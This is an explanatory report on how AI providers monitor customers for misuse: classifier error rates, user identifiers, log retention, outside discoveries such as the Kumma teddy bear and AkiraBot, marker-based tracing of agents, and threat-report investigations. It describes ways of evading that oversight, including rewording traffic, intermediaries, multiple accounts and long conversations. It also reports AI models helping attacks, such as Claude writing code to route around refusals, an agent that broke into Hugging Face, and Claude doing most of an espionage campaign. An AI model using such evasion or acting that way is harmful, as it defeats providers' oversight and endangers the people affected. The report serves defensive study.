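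The provider could also wait for a second flag before cutting a customer off. If the detector's errors were independent from one round to the next, a second round would flag about 903 of the 950 violators again but only 100 of the 9,990 customers wrongly flagged in the first. About 90% of the customers flagged twice would then be violators. The provider would miss another 47 violators and give the others more time to do harm, but it would avoid nearly all the wrongful cut-offs.

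Real errors aren't independent. A firm that tests other companies' defences will look like an attacker next week too, because it will be doing the same work. Suppose half of the 9,990 wrongly flagged customers are firms like this, flagged every time for their ordinary work. After the second round, about 5,045 innocent customers are still flagged, and only 15% of the customers flagged twice are violators. Waiting removes accidental flags but does little to correct a classifier's consistent errors about a line of work. To correct those, the provider needs a person to read the traffic, or information about what the customer does.

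A provider can't have people read everything. At half an hour per case, one reviewer would need close to three years to get through the original 10,940 flags, and about three months for the roughly 1,000 customers flagged twice in the optimistic version.

### Adding up an organisation's scores

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it counts flags. It sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models into risk thresholds. If an organisation repeatedly hits high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and e-mails a warning. It cuts off access to the model only if such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. An honest company can use that time to find out which of its users is responsible.

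Microsoft and Google also wait for repeated signs of abuse before they act. Microsoft e-mails the customer once it has confirmed that abusive behaviour has crossed a threshold. Google may send a project for manual review if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Microsoft, Google and OpenAI don't say how many flags trigger action. That is reasonable, since abusers could use a published limit to work out how much misuse the provider will tolerate, but it leaves careful integrators unable to tell how close they are to the limit.

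A provider that counts flagged requests has to account for how many requests each customer sends. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in a thousand, a business that sends a million requests a day will get a thousand false flags, while a small offender may send only twenty requests, all of them bad. A raw count would rank the large business as the worse offender. The share of requests flagged is a better measure, but a serious offender could still go unnoticed among a large integrator's honest users, so providers also need scores for individual end users.

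For some of its own models, Amazon looks for recurring behaviour in the classifiers' scores without storing the text. This protects customers' privacy, but Amazon can't check later whether a score was right.

### Finding the end user responsible

Suppose the homework app has 20,000 users, and OpenAI flags 60 of its requests in one week. If the app sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can see that 58 of the 60 came from one user. It can then block that user and tell the integrator which account to look at. Without identifiers, OpenAI sees only 60 bad requests from one organisation, which could come from one persistent abuser, many curious children or a badly designed app.

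OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows integrators to send a session ID instead of a user ID if visitors can try the product without logging in. A session ID can group the requests within a session but can't show that the same person came back the next day. IDs also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a product that offers both typed and spoken conversation has to send the same ID separately for each, or one user will look like two.

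Because user identifiers are optional, OpenAI relies on integrators wanting to protect their other users from a block. This incentive works on honest integrators who read the documentation, but not on those that want to hide their users' activity from OpenAI, or on a two-person company that never gets around to adding identifiers. When OpenAI can't separate an abusive user from the rest, it must either tolerate the abuse or cut off all of the integrator's users.

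Requiring end-user IDs would have limits too. Some products have no individual users, such as a program that sorts invoices overnight, and a dishonest integrator could send a new random code with every request. But OpenAI could notice an account with as many "users" as requests. In October 2022 it made end-user IDs a condition of launching an app immediately, and it could require them again for products that the public talks to directly, where they are most useful.

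Anthropic is testing a similar feature called *User Profiles*. An integrator registers each of its customers and receives an ID to send with requests made on that customer's behalf. A profile can represent an end user or a company that the integrator serves, so it could also help Anthropic identify the companies behind an intermediary. In 2024 Microsoft described a tool that scores end users and reports the likely abusers to the integrator, again only if the integrator sends a user code. Microsoft keeps this tool separate from its own abuse monitoring and leaves it to the integrator to act on the report.

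### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Most fail, and each may look like an ordinary refused request, but together they are unmistakable. The document adds that espionage and data extortion campaigns also show up only when classifiers can look across many requests.

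The requests may also cover different topics. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* cites the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A provider that sees these requests together has a reason to look more closely, though a security student might ask the same questions.

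Classifiers detect harms that somebody has already defined. To find others, Anthropic built Clio, a tool that has Claude summarise conversations without private details, groups similar summaries into clusters and labels each cluster. An analyst can see that a few thousand conversations concern, say, product reviews for one shop, without opening any of them. Clio can also reveal patterns that a classifier checking each request separately would miss. When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, it reported that the tool had found a network of automated accounts writing spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules.

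It is less clear how much of this applies to integrators' traffic. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers*, an index of privacy articles for businesses, includes an explanation of Clio, which suggests that businesses' data may go through it. But when Anthropic let outside researchers study usage with a related tool, Anthropic Insights, in 2026, the data came only from consumer accounts, not API customers. Anthropic staff also checked every cluster by hand for quality and privacy before sharing it.

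Clustering works best when many conversations resemble each other. One man using a tutoring app to approach children would probably go unnoticed in a large cluster about homework.

### Linking accounts

A violator can stay under a threshold by spreading requests over several accounts, or return under a new name after a ban. To catch this, a provider looks for details the accounts share. Google, for example, collects billing records and IP addresses and may log device identifiers and cookies, any of which could link two accounts. Providers say very little about how they weigh such signals, presumably because banned customers would then know what to change.

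Some signals that two accounts are linked are much stronger than others. Accounts that send the same long system prompt are very likely running the same product, even if they signed up under different names. Accounts that pay with the same card are probably related, but an agency that builds apps for forty small businesses may pay for all of them with one card. A shared block of IP addresses is weaker evidence, because the accounts may simply rent servers from the same cloud company, as thousands of integrators do.

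A link to a banned customer is useful evidence even when it isn't proof, because linked accounts have a higher base rate of violations. Suppose that 20% of accounts sharing a payment card with a banned customer are violating the policy. Among 1,000 such accounts, the detector from the earlier example would flag 190 of the 200 violators and 8 of the 800 others, so 96% of its flags would be right, compared with 9% among customers in general. The provider can reasonably act faster on these accounts, as long as the 20% comes from past cases rather than a guess.

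Intermediaries make most of these signals unreliable. The provider sees the intermediary's payment card and IP address instead of the developer's, so unrelated developers who use the same intermediary look connected, while a developer with accounts at several intermediaries looks like separate customers.

### Human reviewers

When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. AI models review the sample by default, and people review it when necessary. The human reviewers can look up only material that has been flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval each time and use specially secured computers. At Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and the company records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

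Google's reviewers either confirm the classifier's decision or correct it. They may also write to the customer to ask what the product is for. Amazon may ask too, and under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. A security company can answer in one e-mail and clear up an error that further flagging would not correct. A dishonest customer can also answer, but the provider can then compare the answer with the traffic.

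On its cloud platform, Google by default exempts customers from human review if they have a Master Agreement, a separately negotiated contract that large companies tend to have. Such a customer may well deserve more trust than someone who signs up with a payment card, but it may also serve millions of end users about whom Google learns nothing from the contract.

Microsoft lets approved customers with sensitive data opt out of human review, and warns that detection ["may be less accurate"](S34) without it.

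 The warning from Microsoft fits the arithmetic above, since people are the main check on a classifier that keeps making the same mistake.

### How long the logs last

Reviewers can read only what the provider has kept. Anthropic keeps ordinary API traffic for up to 30 days and can keep anything its classifiers flag for much longer, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Microsoft's current data privacy page gives no number, but a Microsoft employee put the limit at 30 days in a forum answer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

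| Service | What the provider keeps to detect abuse | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged |
| | Scores of flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |
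| Google Cloud, standard tier | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, according to Singh in 2025 |

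Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company doesn't retain conversations by default, except for its most capable models, but it also describes 30 days as "standard data retention" in the customer's settings. It is therefore safer to assume that Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days.

The rules also change quickly. Willison reported in *Preview* that Google would not start logging paid Gemini API traffic until 13 December 2024. In September 2025, Google's cloud platform kept suspicious prompts for up to 30 days, and the limit is now 90 days.

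*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty methods of overseeing AI models in use and compares how long providers keep logs, using documents saved in May 2026. Its figures of 30 days for OpenAI and 90 days for Google Cloud's standard tier match the providers' current pages. Its figure of 60 days for Google's "Advanced AI" tier was out of date when the paper appeared, because Google had published a 30-day limit by August, a month earlier.

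These limits matter most when a complaint arrives late. If a toy said something alarming to a child on 1 October, the conversation could be gone from OpenAI's ordinary logs by 31 October and from the Gemini API's by 25 November. Anthropic would keep it longer if a classifier had flagged it, but an investigator would most want to see the conversations that the classifiers missed, and these are deleted first.

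### What zero data retention removes

A provider can score a request from a customer with zero data retention while processing it. Afterwards, the provider can't reread the text, show it to a reviewer or run an improved classifier over last month's traffic. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers are run on each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), so they miss patterns that appear only across several conversations.

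Zero data retention is less absolute at Anthropic, which may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, and then keep and read what its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

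In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models, and required 30 days of logs on every platform that sells them. In its risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic conceded that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". OpenAI responded in August with a different design, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented as a challenge to Anthropic's rule.

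Under OpenAI's design, the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

This should restore much of OpenAI's ability to see patterns, but its staff still can't review the text themselves. If most alerts are false, as in the invented example, staff can't discover that by reading them. They have to rely on customers to send the evidence, which only innocent customers have a reason to do. OpenAI could treat silence as suspicious, but a hospital or a law firm may be legally unable to share the text.

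Anthropic has since moved towards a similar arrangement. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, which it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026, lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until then, eligible customers can use its Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. On Amazon's platform, this exception runs until 31 December 2026.

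### Published detection rates

None of the five companies' monitoring pages gives the share of violating customers the company catches, the share of its flags that are correct, or the usual time to detection. The 95% and 1% in the example above therefore can't be replaced with real numbers.

In a 2025 paper, Anthropic tested what it calls constitutional classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past its safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. These are good results for a filter on single requests about a narrow, well-defined danger, but they don't show how often Anthropic would notice an integrator running a scam or a toy company ignoring Anthropic's rules on children.

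Ansari's ratings don't fill the gap either. The paper rates identifying accounts and tracing their requests as "currently deployable", which means at least one major provider uses the technology, and explicitly doesn't mean it works against people trying to evade it. In a separate analysis, Ansari judged this method against twelve kinds of adversary and found it adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six. These are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked only the readiness ratings, for seven of the twenty methods.

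Providers could measure much of this themselves. Google's reviewers already confirm or correct classifier decisions, so Google could calculate what share of the reviewed flags are correct. Missed violations are harder to measure because they aren't flagged for review. A provider could set up test accounts that break its rules in known ways, then count how many its monitoring catches and how quickly. It could also have people read a random sample of unflagged traffic, though with one violator per thousand customers the sample would have to be large.

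### Violations that the text doesn't show

All of these methods work best when the text of a request shows the violation. A request for help writing a threat looks much the same whichever product sends it. Other rules concern what the product is for or who uses it. AWS warns government customers that model makers may restrict predictive policing, biometric identification and automated decisions about people. A request to rank streets by past burglaries could come from an insurer, a student or a police force planning its patrols, and only the police force might need permission.

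Products for children are the hardest case of this kind. An explanation of how to light a match would be alarming from a teddy bear, even though the same text is harmless in a camping app. If a company puts a chatbot meant for adults into a toy, the model may answer as its maker intended, and every classifier may correctly score the answers as acceptable for adults. More flags, longer logs and better reviewers won't help much if nothing in the text indicates the listener's age.

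The system prompt is the best place to look for signs of a violation. A company that builds on a model, such as a toymaker, usually sends the same system prompt with every conversation, so the provider could have a model read each new prompt once, which would cost far less than studying every request. This would catch toymakers careless enough to reveal a violation in the prompt. The provider would probably learn about the others from someone who had bought one of their toys.

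## Violations found by outsiders

OpenAI banned or investigated the developers of two soft toys, a spam program and a chatbot that imitated a presidential candidate after people outside the company drew attention to the products. These people could see what each product did, but only OpenAI could look up who was paying for the model.

### Kumma, the teddy bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that later signed up with AI companies as a toymaker, bought four talking toys for its safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One was FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on a web page. On that default setting, the testers got Kumma to tell them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they raised sex or drugs early in a conversation, the bear usually gave a little information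 and changed the subject. But in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself.

OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, so a provider that tested the bear with a few short questions might well have passed it.

The most widely quoted exchange, in which Kumma explained how to strike a match, took place after the researchers had switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, so OpenAI's logs would have had no record of it. The sexual conversations ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have found those if it looked before its usual 30-day limit for keeping logs ran out.

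PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. According to Landymore in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*, OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, puts the suspension a few days later. The start of the violation is much less clear. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so Kumma had been using that model for eighteen months at most. An OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman that the company monitors developers to keep its services from harming minors, but didn't say that it had noticed Kumma this way before PIRG did.

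FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, withdrew all of the company's AI toys and began a safety audit, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. The audit took a week, and the toys went back on sale on 24 November. FoloToy said it had improved its content filters and added safety rules to its cloud system. Combs (2025) reported that PIRG also said FoloToy had changed the bear. FoloToy's public statement described the audit only in general terms, so outsiders couldn't judge how thorough it had been, though a week is long enough to run thousands of long test conversations automatically.

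Reports then conflicted over which model was answering children. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of GPT-5.1 listed as options on FoloToy's web page and inferred that the suspension was over. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI would confirm it. A few days later, AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In December Wang told NBC News that FoloToy was running partly on GPT-5, but OpenAI told the same reporters that FoloToy was still banned. The blog post *AI toys for kids* (2025) quotes both statements.

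These accounts could all be true. Owners can choose between models, so two bears may run on different ones, and FoloToy may have been reaching OpenAI's models through an intermediary's account. The menu may also have been wrong. OpenAI can look up FoloToy's account, so its statement is the best evidence that the account was still closed. It is weaker evidence about whether the bear used OpenAI's models, because the bear may have been using an intermediary's account.

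### The Alilo bunny

In December 2025 PIRG published tests of more toys, including the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, an $84.99 toy sold on Amazon for children aged three and up. In one conversation, which started with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King*, the bunny ended up listing sexual fetishes, according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. The bunny took about twenty minutes to reach sexual topics, twice as long as Kumma.

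Alilo claimed on the packaging and in the manual that its bunny used ChatGPT. OpenAI told NBC News that Alilo was not a customer. OpenAI said it was investigating and would act if Alilo was using its services against its terms. It doesn't appear to have published the result. It is not known when the violation began, and there is no date on which access ended because OpenAI had no Alilo account to close.

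Alilo may have bought access through an intermediary, or hired a contractor that held the account. Either way, OpenAI could cut off the bunny's access once it found the right account. But Alilo may instead have used a cheaper model and put ChatGPT's name on the box to sell more toys. OpenAI would then have no access to revoke, and could only complain about the use of its name.

### AkiraBot

AkiraBot is a program that posts advertisements for a dubious search optimization service in the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. The security company SentinelOne obtained several archives of the program's code, the oldest with files from September 2024, and published its analysis as *AkiraBot*.

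AkiraBot copies text from the target's website and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a message template and an instruction to act as "a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". The model writes a message that names the business and describes what it does. AkiraBot then gets past the site's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, and posts the message through a changing set of internet addresses. Because every message is different, a spam filter that looks for repeated text is likely to miss them. The program's records listed more than 420,000 targeted websites, and it had succeeded on more than 80,000 of them.

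OpenAI could see only AkiraBot's requests for messages, and asking for a friendly sales message to a candle shop is ordinary marketing work. AkiraBot defeated the CAPTCHAs and posted the spam outside OpenAI's systems. The best clue in the traffic was probably that the same instruction kept arriving for different businesses, but a legitimate marketing agency could have produced that pattern too.

SentinelOne's evidence included two OpenAI API keys, which OpenAI could look up immediately. Every version of the program contained one of them. OpenAI replied that it had disabled "the API key involved" and would disable any associated assets it found. It mentioned only one key, so it is unclear what happened to the other.

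Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers' Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale* dates the campaign's end to February 2025, which would mean it took about five months to detect. SentinelOne describes the activity as running "to present", so the spammers may have had access for longer. SentinelOne expected them to keep adapting as websites improved their defences.

### Dean.Bot

Dean.Bot imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. It appeared in January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary. We Deserve Better, a political group that supported Phillips, had hired the start-up Delphi to build it. The bot told users that it was an AI, but OpenAI's rules at the time forbade political campaigning and imitating real people without their consent.

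The Washington Post reported on the group and its bot on 18 January. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account the next day, and Delphi took the bot down. The violation had probably lasted days rather than months. The account belonged to Delphi, the contractor, so OpenAI might have found nothing by searching its customer list for the candidate or the group that paid for the bot.

### Matching a product to an account

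OpenAI acted fastest when outsiders could tell it whose account to look for.

| Product | Violation began | Who found it | Access ended | Link to an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot | Probably January 2024 | The Washington Post | 19 January 2024 | The builder's name |
| AkiraBot | By September 2024 | SentinelOne | February 2025 or later | API keys in the code |
| Kumma | Unknown | PIRG | About 14 November 2025 | The maker's name and its choice of model |
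| Alilo bunny | Unknown | PIRG | No known account | Only the maker's claim to use ChatGPT |

The company behind a product may sell it under another name, hire a contractor to write the software and reach the model through an intermediary's account. The provider may know only the intermediary. Curio, another toymaker in PIRG's tests, named OpenAI in its privacy policy as a company that might receive children's information, but OpenAI told NBC News that Curio wasn't a customer. Both statements could be true if Curio's requests went through an intermediary.

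AI companies' names are common on other toys, where they are as doubtful as on the bunny. Amazon searches for toys with names such as OpenAI or DeepSeek turned up more than 100 items, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Inspecting a toy's internet traffic may not show whose model it uses, because the toy usually contacts only its maker's server.

The provider can search its own logs for words that only one product is likely to use. Kumma, for instance, introduced itself as "your best AI friend". If FoloToy put that line in the system prompt, OpenAI could have found every account sending it. This works less well for a product with no catchphrase, or one whose greeting is a recording that never reaches the model.

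### Tracing a product with planted text

An investigator can also say something distinctive to the product and ask the provider to search for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own, for example by browsing websites or messaging people. It illustrates the difficulty of tracing an agent with a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own tests. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was the attacker only when the two investigations connected.

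In one method for tracing an agent to an account, an authorised investigator, such as the police or a website's abuse team, plants a marker in something the agent will read and notes when the agent reads it. The investigator then asks the provider to search all sessions active around that time, and the provider returns a ranked list of matching accounts. The provider runs the search itself, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations.

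The simplest marker is an exact piece of text, such as an invented order number. When these markers reached the model unchanged, the researchers recovered every one they had planted in conversations and hacking exercises. But a program may summarise a web page before passing it to the model, and speech recognition may garble a code. For a talking toy, an odd sentence made of common words, such as "my purple tortoise plays the trombone", should survive speech recognition better than a serial number.

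A dishonest operator can have another model reword everything before it reaches the provider, which destroys an exact marker, so the researchers hid the marker in the text's meaning or style. In their conversation test, they listed 30 writing habits, secretly picked five and worked them into one side of a chat. The provider's classifier then searched for conversations that showed at least three of the five. An operator who knew the list but not the selection would have to remove 28 of the 30 habits to be sure of escaping detection.

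The table gives the results with five hidden traits, for simulated chats, web pages and hacking exercises.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
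| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did little to prevent detection, but an operator who knew the list of traits could defeat the five-trait version in most conversations. With nine traits planted, the provider still found 84.7% of marked conversations after the targeted rewriting, which also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. An operator could instead discard every conversation that showed too many of the listed traits. At one of the stricter settings, that meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations, so a toy that did this would ignore most of what children said to it.

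As with classifier flags, one match isn't enough to justify a ban. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. The investigator could repeat the test with five new traits. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two innocent accounts would match both times, and the real one would have a 93% chance of doing so. Repeating the test is easy with a toy, because its owner can talk to it as often as necessary.

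These are laboratory results from conversations written by a model, and the researchers didn't search a commercial provider's logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones they were compared with, which may have made them easier to find. The false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

The method also depends on the provider keeping logs and agreeing to search them, so it would fail for an account with zero data retention unless the provider searched during the conversation. Someone could misuse such searches to unmask an innocent person, so Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies and to record each one. A consumer group would need to be authorised itself or work with a partner that was.

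The simple version might well have been enough for the Alilo bunny. PIRG could have spoken an odd sentence to it and told OpenAI the exact minute. If OpenAI found the sentence, it would have an account to investigate, though the account might belong to an intermediary. If PIRG tried several sentences and OpenAI found none of them, the bunny was probably running on another company's model.

### What an outside report should contain

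SentinelOne's findings were easy to act on because they included the keys, the model's name, the prompt and the program's own records. Someone testing a toy or an app from outside will rarely have the keys, but can still give the provider most of what it needs:

- The product's name and version, where and when the tester bought it, and every company named on the box, in the app store and in the privacy policy. Any of these companies might hold the account.
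- Which model the product was using, and how the tester knows. A setting in a menu is better evidence than a logo, though Kumma's menu shows that it isn't proof.
- The full text of both sides of the conversation, with the date, the time to the minute and the time zone. It should include at least one odd sentence that the provider can search for.
- How many times the tester tried, how long each conversation lasted and who raised the subject first. A bear that brings up sex by itself is a different problem from one that answers after an hour of pressure.
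- Which rule the product seems to break, with photographs of the packaging or advertising if the rule depends on who the product is for.
- Any API key or account number found in the product. The tester should send this privately, since anyone who sees a published key could use it until the provider disables it.

The report should also arrive before the provider deletes its logs. A group waiting to publish its findings can send the provider the evidence early and still publish as planned.

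### How many violations outsiders find

Four publicised cases can't show what share of violations outsiders find. They became public because an outsider noticed something and a journalist or researcher wrote about it. The same four stories could have appeared whether OpenAI had quietly stopped a thousand other toys before anyone complained or had missed a thousand. All four cases involve OpenAI, which may reflect how well known ChatGPT is more than how well OpenAI polices its customers.

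A provider could get a better estimate of its detection rate by starting with products that nobody had chosen because of a complaint. Investigators could buy a sample of the toys that PIRG found advertised as running on leading models, use planted sentences to identify those that really run on one provider's model, and test them for violations. The provider would then reveal which of the offenders it had already flagged. If it had flagged 5 out of 25, its detection rate for such toys would be about 20%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. The estimate wouldn't apply to products like AkiraBot, whose makers don't advertise what they do.

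## Investigating suspected misuse and publishing threat reports

After a flag or complaint points the provider to an account, investigators have to find out what the customer was doing and which other accounts belong to the same people, and decide whether to cut them off at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe some of this work in published *threat reports*, which cover misuse they found and accounts they banned. These reports are the best public record of how investigations go, but few of their cases involve a company with a product like the homework app.

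### An investigation from start to finish

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes how the company followed up.

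Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant, Anthropic investigated further, partly because of the military link. It found that the request would normally have come through an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through American servers to disguise where it came from, and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. But its developers also used Claude for their own work through accounts outside that service, where they described the researchers as customers who disliked having their requests blocked.

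Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks they were developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and had changed it to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

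### Leads, linked accounts and names

A classifier supplied the first signal in that case, but the signal often comes from other companies or researchers. OpenAI began investigating a Russian propaganda account aimed at Africa after a lead from Meta, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign because OpenAI had warned it about banned users returning to OpenAI's service. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, two began with outside tips. Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations for the other seven, without explaining how it first noticed them.

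Investigators then look for related accounts. One person in Bangladesh spread a fake-news operation over 29 Claude accounts, but used a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A French advertising agency ran about 70 news sites that looked independent, but shared hosting led Anthropic to a single account behind them all. An October 2025 OpenAI case study describes a ChatGPT account registered with an e-mail address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

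Identifying the people behind the accounts is harder, though they sometimes reveal who they are. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers and job roles in conversation with Claude. Other evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group that wrote in Korean, was active at hours that fitted the region and worked on themes from a security company's report about attacks on South Korean diplomats. All of this matched what the security industry knows about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to name a culprit.

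A provider can ban an account for breaking the rules without knowing who runs it. But who it thinks is responsible affects how many accounts it bans. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was writing software for armed drones, though eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. It banned every account it could link to the team, because the team could otherwise have carried on from one of the eight. Banning this widely makes a mistaken link much more damaging, because a customer who has broken no rule loses access for someone else's offence.

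Providers can block new accounts as well as ban existing ones. When OpenAI acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

### When to keep watching

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious networks of resale accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning the accounts one by one, because banning the first account found warns everyone else in the network.

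Offenders also reveal more the longer they keep their access. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. In late October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned from this request that the operation had gone ahead without its model, which it would have missed if it had closed the account after the first request. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open on purpose.

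Other people can be harmed while a provider observes a suspicious account. In April 2026 a network of fraudulent dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day, to at least 25,000 people. Each extra day of observation would have let the apps deceive more of them. Investigators have even less time to stop computer intrusions. One group in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so waiting until the next morning would have been too late.

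A provider has little reason to wait before cutting off a stolen API key, because the account's owner is a victim and is paying for the attacker's requests. Yet one criminal group used a stolen Anthropic key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking hacktivist used several in a month-long campaign. Anthropic doesn't disclose when it noticed either attacker, so the delay may have come from slow detection rather than a decision to watch.

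Watching suspicious accounts is easiest to justify when the provider can refuse the harmful requests in the meantime, as Anthropic's classifier did with the grant application. When it can't, investigators need a deadline and a specific reason to keep watching, such as identifying a second group of accounts. Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's from February 2026 gives a rule for how long investigators may wait or who must approve the delay.

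### Sharing indicators

After banning a group, providers often share *indicators* that help other companies recognise it, such as web domains, IP addresses and account names. Anthropic published the dating network's domains, a server address and the technical names of two apps. It privately gave Apple and Google more details, including how the apps had deceived app store reviewers. It also alerted the AI companies whose models the network had used for other tasks.

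Many indicators go out of date quickly. A new domain costs a few dollars, and a Russian espionage group in the same report automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A group's working habits are harder to change, so Anthropic also builds detectors around them.

Sharing tips can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a developer as a scammer and three others act on the label, the developer loses four suppliers and may never learn why. A company that receives a tip should check it against its own records before acting on it. Anthropic, for example, did its own investigation of OpenAI's tip about Kenya before it removed the account.

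In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service, and the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. A lawsuit is much slower than a ban, but it can reach equipment that the provider doesn't control.

### People using a chatbot or a coding tool

The best-known investigation began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a small number. Anthropic published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that November. It didn't say when the campaign started, so we don't know how long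 it took to detect.

The spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had no product of their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The certification company AI CERTs noted that some researchers urged caution because outsiders had done little to validate the findings. The percentage is especially hard to check because it depends on how Anthropic divided the operation into steps, and only Anthropic had the logs.

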